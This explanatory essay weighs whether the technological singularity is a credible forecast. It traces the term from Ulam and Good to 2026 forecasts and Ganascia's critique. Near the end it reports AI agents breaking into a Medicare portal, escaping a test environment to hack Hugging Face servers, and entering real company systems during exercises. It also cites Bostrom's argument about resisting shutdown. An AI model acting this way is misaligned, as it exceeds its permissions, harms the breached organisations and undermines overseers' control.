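# Is the technological singularity a credible forecast or a marketing myth?

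## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Proponents think it likely, and some expect it within the lifetimes of many people now alive. Critics doubt it, and one of them, the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, calls it a myth that serves the companies promoting it. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because writers have used the word for quite different predictions since 1958.

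### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no sensible value, as with 1/x when x is zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary for his friend and colleague. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase in a long tribute, and it does not mention thinking machines.

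The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also favoured building it, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early.

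In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" because at that point we would have to discard our models of the world. He remarked that von Neumann, in Ulam's sentence, was apparently still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He described four ways it might happen: people might build a thinking computer, large computer networks might "wake up" along with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself.

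The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from intelligence to the pace of technological change. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which people merge with their machines. He attributes this pace to what he calls accelerating returns, meaning that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. He too cites the 1958 sentence, but he presents it as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, whereas Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

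In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in many different senses and it had acquired techno-utopian connotations. He wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

The drift in meaning also causes problems for critics. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) defines the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence in an irreversible "but benevolent" co-evolution. This definition is close to Kurzweil's view. It poorly matches the views of Vinge, who named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and Good, who thought his machine would be our last necessary invention only if it were docile enough to tell us how to control it. An objection to the benevolent merger could therefore be right without applying to Vinge or Good.

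### Three claims under one name

The most useful classification of singularity views by I. J. Good's successors is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). Yudkowsky gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong version, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything we know. The strong version adds that this future will be absolutely unpredictable,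 just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played at its level. The school of Good and Yudkowsky, the intelligence explosion, holds that intelligence makes technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In its strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction gone critical, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

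Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting a period that is unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim. It also assumes a pace of progress that a strong intelligence explosion would have exceeded long before then.

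One of the core claims can also be true while another is false. If computing keeps getting cheaper on schedule for another century but nobody ever builds a machine that does original research, accelerating change is true and there is neither an explosion nor a horizon. If AI research instead stalls for thirty years until one laboratory stumbles on a system that improves itself from mediocre to superhuman in a month, there is an explosion without a smooth curve leading up to it.

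Whether such an explosion would also make the future unpredictable is a separate question. In 1997, a spectator who knew how strong Deep Blue was could have made a decent guess at the winner of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without being able to predict its moves. People might likewise foresee what a superintelligence would achieve without knowing how. The future could also become unpredictable without an explosion, if biologists raised one generation of people far cleverer than any before, who then failed to produce anyone cleverer still.

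Evidence for one of these claims does not therefore support the others. A steady upward trend in test scores supports the claim that change is accelerating, but it does not show whether a machine can repeatedly improve itself.

### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Forecasters often date milestones that would come before any singularity, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, which Grba attributes to the lack of an agreed understanding of intelligence, and what a forecast predicts depends on the definition it uses. Bostrom describes general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. The expert surveys he reports asked instead about "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human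 professions at least as well as a typical human. Machines could meet these two definitions years apart. A system might do most office jobs after heavy training for each and still lack common sense, and even a superb general reasoner could not do a plumber's work without a body.

Superintelligence sets a much higher bar, requiring a machine to be far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He thought most speculation considered only the weak kind. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

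Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, is the proposed route from AGI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. If each generation of machines took twice as long as its predecessor to find the next improvement of the same size, the machines would keep improving, but at a slowing rate rather than an explosive one.

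The experts in Bostrom's surveys evidently did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly once machines reached human level. Assuming that human-level machine intelligence existed, the combined sample gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and 75% within thirty. Bostrom thought a fast transition more likely than they did, and he warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. The surveys are also more than a decade old, but they do show that a person can expect AGI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

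### Does anything become infinite?

Let x be the level of technology, on whatever scale, and x₀ its starting level. If x grows at a rate kx, in proportion to itself, it follows the exponential curve x₀·e^(kt), which doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. If x grows at a rate kx², its percentage growth rises as it gets bigger, and it follows the curve x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t). The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(k·x₀), where the curve has no value and so has a mathematical singularity. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, the two curves are as follows.

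| Time | Growth at rate kx | Growth at rate kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | diverges |

The exponential doubles about every 6.9 units of time. The second curve, a hyperbola, takes 5 units to double the first time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within 10 units.

Kurzweil's singularity belongs in or near the first column. He concedes that, mathematically, growth rates will still be finite, though so extreme that they appear to rupture history. He sometimes finds "double exponential" growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but that is also finite at every date. A plain exponential has no special moment. Any two stretches of equal length are scaled copies of each other, so the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, moves when someone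 rescales the vertical axis. The curve's shape therefore can't supply a date for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date of around 2045 comes largely from extrapolating hardware, together with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

Hyperbolic growth is easy to produce in a mathematical model. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that in models current at the time, even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This is because any exponent above 1 makes the curve diverge. If the exponent in the example were 1.1 instead of 2, the curve would still diverge, but at time 100 instead of 10. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to get than recent economics-inspired models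 suggest, because the time needed to go once around the feedback loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. He also draws attention to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

Some real data do follow hyperbolas. The best-known example is world population, which long followed a curve that would reach infinity around 2026. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) describes that trend breaking down, mostly because fertility fell, with a change of regime already looking inevitable "long before 2026". A fitted hyperbola is decent evidence that something will change before the curve diverges, but poor evidence about what will change.

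Some models are called singularities even though they involve no runaway growth. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) includes a "linear singularity", which need not involve any acceleration, and a logistic one, in which growth limits itself and the singularity is the inflexion point, where change is fastest before it slows. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point, asking what made it interesting apart from its definition.

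None of this refutes the prediction that machines will outthink us. One reader of *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, agreed that a literal singularity is unlikely but pointed out that his own definition did not need one. He defined the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours and can build still more intelligent machines, at whatever speed. That seems right. The mathematical argument defeats only the metaphor, so the claim about machines has to be judged separately.

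### Testable forecasts, and what "myth" can mean

A forecast can be checked only if it specifies an event that outsiders could recognise, a date and a probability. Ulam's sentence has none of these. Good's forecast had all three, at least roughly. He gave better than even odds that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century, but none was. One miss at those odds doesn't show that a forecaster is unreliable, though repeated misses would.

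Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, but that window closes soon. If he were wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue the trend. Few forecasters on either side are this specific. Kurzweil's "irreversibly transformed" is much vaguer, since two honest observers in 2045 could disagree about whether it had happened. His prediction that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, by conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person, is easier to score, once someone has fixed the rules of the test.

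The word "myth" is similarly loose. A critic who uses it may mean that the forecast is false, that it is unfounded because the reasons offered do not support it, or that it is self-serving because the people who spread it gain from it. Each charge needs its own evidence, because none entails another. For example, a drug company profits from the claim that its drug works, but a trial may still show that it does, and an unfounded guess sometimes turns out to be true.

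Grba switches between two of these. He calls the assumption that material technology can lift the constraints of material existence "unsubstantiated", and he traces the industry's bold predictions partly to "opportunistic temptations". But he says it is "unknown" whether computation can reproduce human intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying it can't. He also repeats the old gibe that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that this line was a fake fourth school for people who hadn't encountered any of the real ones. The likeness to religion may help explain why the idea appeals to some people, but it isn't evidence about what machines will be able to do.

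The motive argument is that a forecast deserves less belief because the people who make it profit from it. This is a sensible rule for weighing testimony. It applies most strongly where the public has only a company's word to go on, and much less where outsiders can repeat the measurement.

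## Who forecasts it, for when, and on what grounds?

Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades. Sam Altman and Elon Musk say the singularity is already here, a group of full-time AI forecasters expects machines to take over AI research in 2027, and the median member of one expert panel expects AGI around 2050. Ray Kurzweil made the best-known predictions, which are human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

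### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil explains his law of accelerating returns by describing how one technology replaces another. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near its physical limits. As it levels off, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which then begins its own S-curve. He argues that these successive S-curves together form a smooth exponential.

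Kurzweil's main evidence is the growth in the number of calculations per second that one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, his data points stay close to a line across five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil therefore expects the trend to continue after transistors stop shrinking, as it continued after vacuum tubes were replaced. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, when his previous book on the subject appeared. That is one doubling every sixteen months from 2005 to 2023.

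To get from hardware to a date, he also has to estimate how much computation a mind requires. In 2005 he put it at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nobody knows this number well, but with exponential growth at one doubling every sixteen months, even a thousandfold underestimate delays the date by only about thirteen years. The weaker step is the assumption that, once the hardware is cheap enough, somebody will have software that uses it as well as a brain does. Critics also dispute whether the exponential growth has to continue.

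Kurzweil keeps both dates in his 2024 book. In an interview with the *Guardian* that year, he said AI might need a few years beyond 2029 to match the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. He expects tiny devices to connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045, his date for the singularity, he expects this merger to have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold.

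### What the laboratory leaders have said

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicted that 2026 would bring systems that can work out novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. Such predictions would be impossible beyond an event horizon in Vinge's sense, but Altman meant something more gradual. AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that this differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided.

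He went further on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) warned readers not to take this as confirmation that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Traders on the betting site Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

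Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a narrower term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He also called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

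OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the company's target as an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can set a goal without thinking it will probably meet it. In October 2025, Altman described the date as an internal goal that OpenAI might completely fail to meet, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

Musk's most recent announcement came on 22 November 2026, two days after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Replying to a joke about the proof on X, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* gives the first word as "Unequivocal" in its headline but "Undeniable" in the article. Musk did not name the model he meant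 or offer any specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that fully self-driving cars still do not exist, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes much more precise forecasts. It became famous for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published the scenario, but that their medians were somewhat later, meaning they thought it would probably take longer.

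The group has since moved its dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

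The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

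The main cause was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

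They then extrapolated to a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. A trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle gives late 2027, and a trend in self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. These methods rely heavily on data from a short period at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

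Forecasts that change this much in a year are fragile, and another surprising report could change them again. But the group lengthened its timelines when it thought progress was slower, so it does not always move the date closer.

Others who follow the field closely hold similar but not identical views. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The Anthropic researcher Tao Lin personally forecasts "broadly superhuman" AI, at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, for about the end of 2027 (The Free Press Journal, *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the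 chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, twenty-two researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They do not predict a date for one, but they conclude that it is possible, that AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years, and that governments should prepare.

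The paper's one dated forecast is that months-long AI research projects will be automated by mid-2028, which the authors base on "some tentative extrapolations" of METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If a model could manage twelve-hour tasks in February 2026, doubling every three months would bring it to tasks of nearly four working years by June 2028. Doubling every four months would bring it to about nine working months, and doubling every seven months to only about five working weeks. The forecast could therefore still hold if the trend slowed modestly, but not if it returned to the earlier rate.

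Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast AI might progress once it does all AI research. The speed depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce of AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about seventeen months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

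This estimate is conditional, and its timeline starts only at full automation. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1. The calculation also leaves out other factors the authors discuss that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months. They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

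A person can put their name to this paper without predicting an early date. Hinton, for example, told Fortune (2026) that he thinks AI will close the gap with Albert Einstein, but "maybe not in the next few years". He expects to see "things like that" within about twenty years.

### Slower forecasts

Among prominent recent forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's puts AGI furthest away. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of experts along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single occupation could delay the date for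 years.

Those medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. This is a rough figure, because medians from different questions do not combine exactly, but it means 2050 is too early to be their unconditional median.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The median forecast is 2042.

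Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict earlier dates. As of 26 July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system must pass a Turing test, answer questions that require common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one must pass a harder Turing test, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car.

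### The forecasts side by side

A median is the date by which the forecaster, or the typical member of a group, gives the event a 50% chance. Rows without a probability record a date, a target or a claim about the present.

| Who | Event | Date | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Not given | Price-performance of computing |
| Kurzweil | Merger with machines multiplies human intelligence a millionfold | 2045 | Not given | Same curve, extended |
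| Altman | "The singularity", undefined | July 2026 | Stated as fact | Personal judgement |
| Amodei | Recursive self-improvement begins | September 2026 | Stated as fact | Developments across the industry |
| Musk | Superintelligence, undefined | November 2026 | Stated as fact | No specific evidence; followed an announced proof |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target only | Company plan |
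| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | "Likely", without a major deliberate slowdown | METR's report, trends and a model |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Same |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Under 50% | Personal judgement |
| Lin | AI as good as the best expert in almost every field | About end of 2027 | Not given | Personal judgement |
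| Chan and colleagues | Months-long AI research projects automated | Mid-2028 | "Tentative" | Time-horizon trend |
| Hinton | AI closes the gap with Einstein | Within about 20 years | Not given | Personal judgement |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Median | Users' forecasts |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Median | Users' forecasts |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Median, if science continues | Survey of AI researchers |
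| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical work | 2047 | Median, if AGI comes before 2100 | Survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050 | Same | Survey |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Claims that the singularity has already begun depend almost entirely on what the word means. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Altman's claim is plausible under that definition, because METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. IBTimes UK explained the same remark with a stricter definition, under which AI must also surpass human intelligence and improve itself faster than people can predict or control. The claim is hard to defend under that definition, because METR found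 that human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tested several definitions, including Kurzweil's merger with machines and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and judged that none had been met. He seems right about those two. But an announcement without a definition is hard to refute, because the person who made it can always switch to a weaker definition.

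LeCun's point about driving also depends on the definition. It is a fair reply to a claim that machines now surpass people at everything, but it does not count against the AI Futures Project's prediction for 2027 or the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, because an AI could do all the world's research and office work without being able to drive a car.

Small changes in wording can also shift the dates people give, even when they are trying to be precise. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the researchers asked about the full automation of every occupation, the median was 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a 69-year gap is difficult to justify. It suggests that many respondents had no settled view, which is a reason to treat any single survey median as approximate.

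The largest gap between the serious forecasts is mostly a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not a difference in definitions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would almost certainly also beat a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a median of 2050 for that easier milestone. Some of this gap of more than twenty years may come from timing, since the institute surveyed its panel about six months before METR's report. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

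Forecasters can also disagree when their dates are similar. Kurzweil's date for people merging with machines, 2045, is only two years before the superforecasters' date for AGI, 2047. But his date for human-level AI is 2029, eighteen years before theirs.

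## Why does Jean-Gabriel Ganascia call the singularity a myth?

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia thinks the singularity is a science fiction story and that the real dangers of digital technology are political. He is a professor of computer science at Sorbonne University in Paris, trained in engineering and philosophy. Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* lists his theses on knowledge-based systems (1983) and symbolic learning (1987). He later chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre. His best-known statement on the singularity is *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), a short book for general readers.

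A year later, he summarised his position in an article for The UNESCO Courier's *The promises and the threats* (2018). He distinguishes two meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first is a scientific discipline that uses machines to simulate the faculties of intelligence, founded at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The second is an artificial being that has its own intelligence and competes with us. He traces this second idea to legends such as the golem, a figure brought to life in Jewish folklore, and names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil among those who revived it. He declines to discuss it further because, "at least for now", it comes from imagination and science fiction, not from experiments or observations. Eight years later, the machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan made much the same complaint about the word "superintelligence" in an interview with Cerf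 (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*.

### What he concedes

The magazine's editors introduced the article by asking whether machines are likely to become smarter than humans and answering "No". Ganascia is more careful. He writes that the discipline rests on the conjecture that people can describe every cognitive function precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it, and that in more than sixty years nothing has disproved this conjecture or irrefutably proved it.

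Ganascia argues that the forecast is unfounded, which is weaker than saying it is false. He does not claim that a machine as capable as a person is impossible. An open conjecture doesn't establish a probability, so the fact that nobody has ruled out superintelligence doesn't show that it will probably arrive by 2045.

Most proponents would agree, and say that they have filled the gap. Kurzweil offers his curve of computing prices, and the forecasters of 2026 offer measurements of what AI systems can do. Ganascia's "at least for now" matters because he was judging the evidence of 2018, and that judgement has to be made again when the evidence changes. Chan and colleagues, for example, rely on measurements that nobody had made when he wrote.

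In the same article, Ganascia concedes that machines "are exceeding our cognitive faculties in most fields", and that computers can analyse and reconstruct most dimensions of intelligence, except perhaps humour. This is consistent with his critique of the idea that machines will have purposes of their own, because a machine can be extremely skilful without having any. Better test scores would therefore not refute him, but his critique also does not count against forecasts about skill alone. For example, the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher would not need a will to be better at research than the people it replaces.

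Ganascia also objects to how the change is supposed to happen. In an interview for La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he rejected the idea of a "sudden and dramatic pivotal moment" at which machines seize power. He added that our future will depend on what people do, not on machines. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, who presents the singularity as inevitable. It does not apply to Lifland and colleagues, who made their forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. An intelligence explosion could also happen without machines seizing power.

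Ganascia is equally doubtful about merging with machines. When asked about implants that would add to our memory, he replied that memory is more than storage. It can be conscious, subconscious or associative, and it is spread across the brain. His doubts seem well placed for the 2030s, when Kurzweil expects devices to link our brains to the cloud. Engineers do sometimes succeed without fully understanding an organ. Cochlear implants, for example, restore some hearing by sending the auditory nerve a crude signal that the brain learns to interpret. But adding memories is much harder than sending signals through an existing sense.

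### Does a machine need a will to be dangerous?

In the Courier article, Ganascia grants that machines can act without supervision, but he calls this autonomy "purely technological", meaning that a chain of physical causes leads from the information a machine takes in to the decision it makes. Machines lack moral autonomy because they do not choose their own ends. They "do not have a will of their own", he writes, and remain subject to the objectives that people assign to them. He concludes that they pose no existential threat to humanity.

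The appeal to physical causes is weak on its own because, as far as anyone knows, a chain of physical causes also links what a person sees to what they decide. If people nevertheless choose their own ends and machines do not, something else must explain the difference, and that explanation is missing from the article.

Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that machines are intelligent only thanks to the intelligence people put into them. This claim has a similar problem. People may be the source of machines' abilities, but that doesn't limit those abilities. For example, none of the people who gave Deep Blue its chess knowledge could have beaten Kasparov.

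The larger problem is the inference that a machine with no will poses no threat. Bostrom argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. His argument for worrying about superintelligence doesn't assume that the machine would rebel. People might choose the goal, and the machine might pursue it in ways they would never have approved.

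There were small examples in 2026, several of them reported in Senioractu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting statistics on health spending in Australia forced its way into a Medicare statistics portal and opened files, some of which were not public. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to learn how to pass the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security exercises, after being told they were in a simulation. One model continued after working out that its target was probably a real company.

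Ganascia could fairly reply that people had set the task in each case. The agent in Australia was looking for health statistics only because someone had asked for them. But nobody had asked it to break into anything. The incidents are therefore compatible with his premise, but they show that his conclusion does not follow from it.

The premise may not hold either. Developers train a modern model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than by writing its objectives into it, so the model may pursue something slightly different from what they intended. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, claims that he and his former colleagues do not know how to stop models from setting their own objectives. This is one man's testimony, and break-ins at a few organisations fall far short of human extinction. But they do suggest that whether a machine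 has a will, in the philosopher's sense, is the wrong test of its safety.

### Moore's law and the S-curve

Kurzweil's dates depend on computation getting cheaper, which is why many critics challenge Moore's law. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, take Ganascia's book as their starting point and argue that the law is a poor basis for prediction. Engineers will eventually be unable to make components any smaller, and companies interpret the trend to suit themselves. In 2022, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that Moore's law was over while launching new graphics chips, and a few days later the head of Intel said it was alive. Nvidia benefits if customers believe they need its parallel processors, while Intel benefits if investors believe it can keep shrinking components.

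The computer scientist Gérard Berry went further at a seminar recorded in Berry (2019), *Où va l'informatique ?*. He said that Moore's law is a concerted industrial decision to double the number of components in a given area every two years, not a law of physics. By his figures, the industry kept to it remarkably well, going from 2,400 transistors in the first microprocessor in 1970 to nearly 30 billion in the largest chips in 2019, or one doubling every 2.1 years. But he expected the real limits to be economic, and thought the industry might run out of money before it reached the physical ones. A Samsung factory for one generation of chips had cost about $12 billion, and each factory for the next would cost $20–30 billion. One major manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, had already dropped out for lack of money rather than for technical reasons.

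A trend that companies maintain on purpose can end when it is no longer profitable, and its past regularity won't help much in predicting that. It can also continue for as long as somebody is willing to pay for it.

Critics often add, correctly, that no exponential can go on for ever, but Kurzweil's forecast needs growth to continue only until 2045. At his rate of one doubling every sixteen months, there would be about sixteen and a half doublings between 2023 and 2045, or growth of roughly 90,000-fold. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation gives the usual reply from believers in the singularity, that physics allows far more computation in a given amount of matter than anyone has achieved, so a slowdown would only postpone the date. If doublings came every three years, the same growth would take until about 2072. That reply fails if growth stops altogether after, say, five more doublings,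 because cheaper hardware would then never reach that total.

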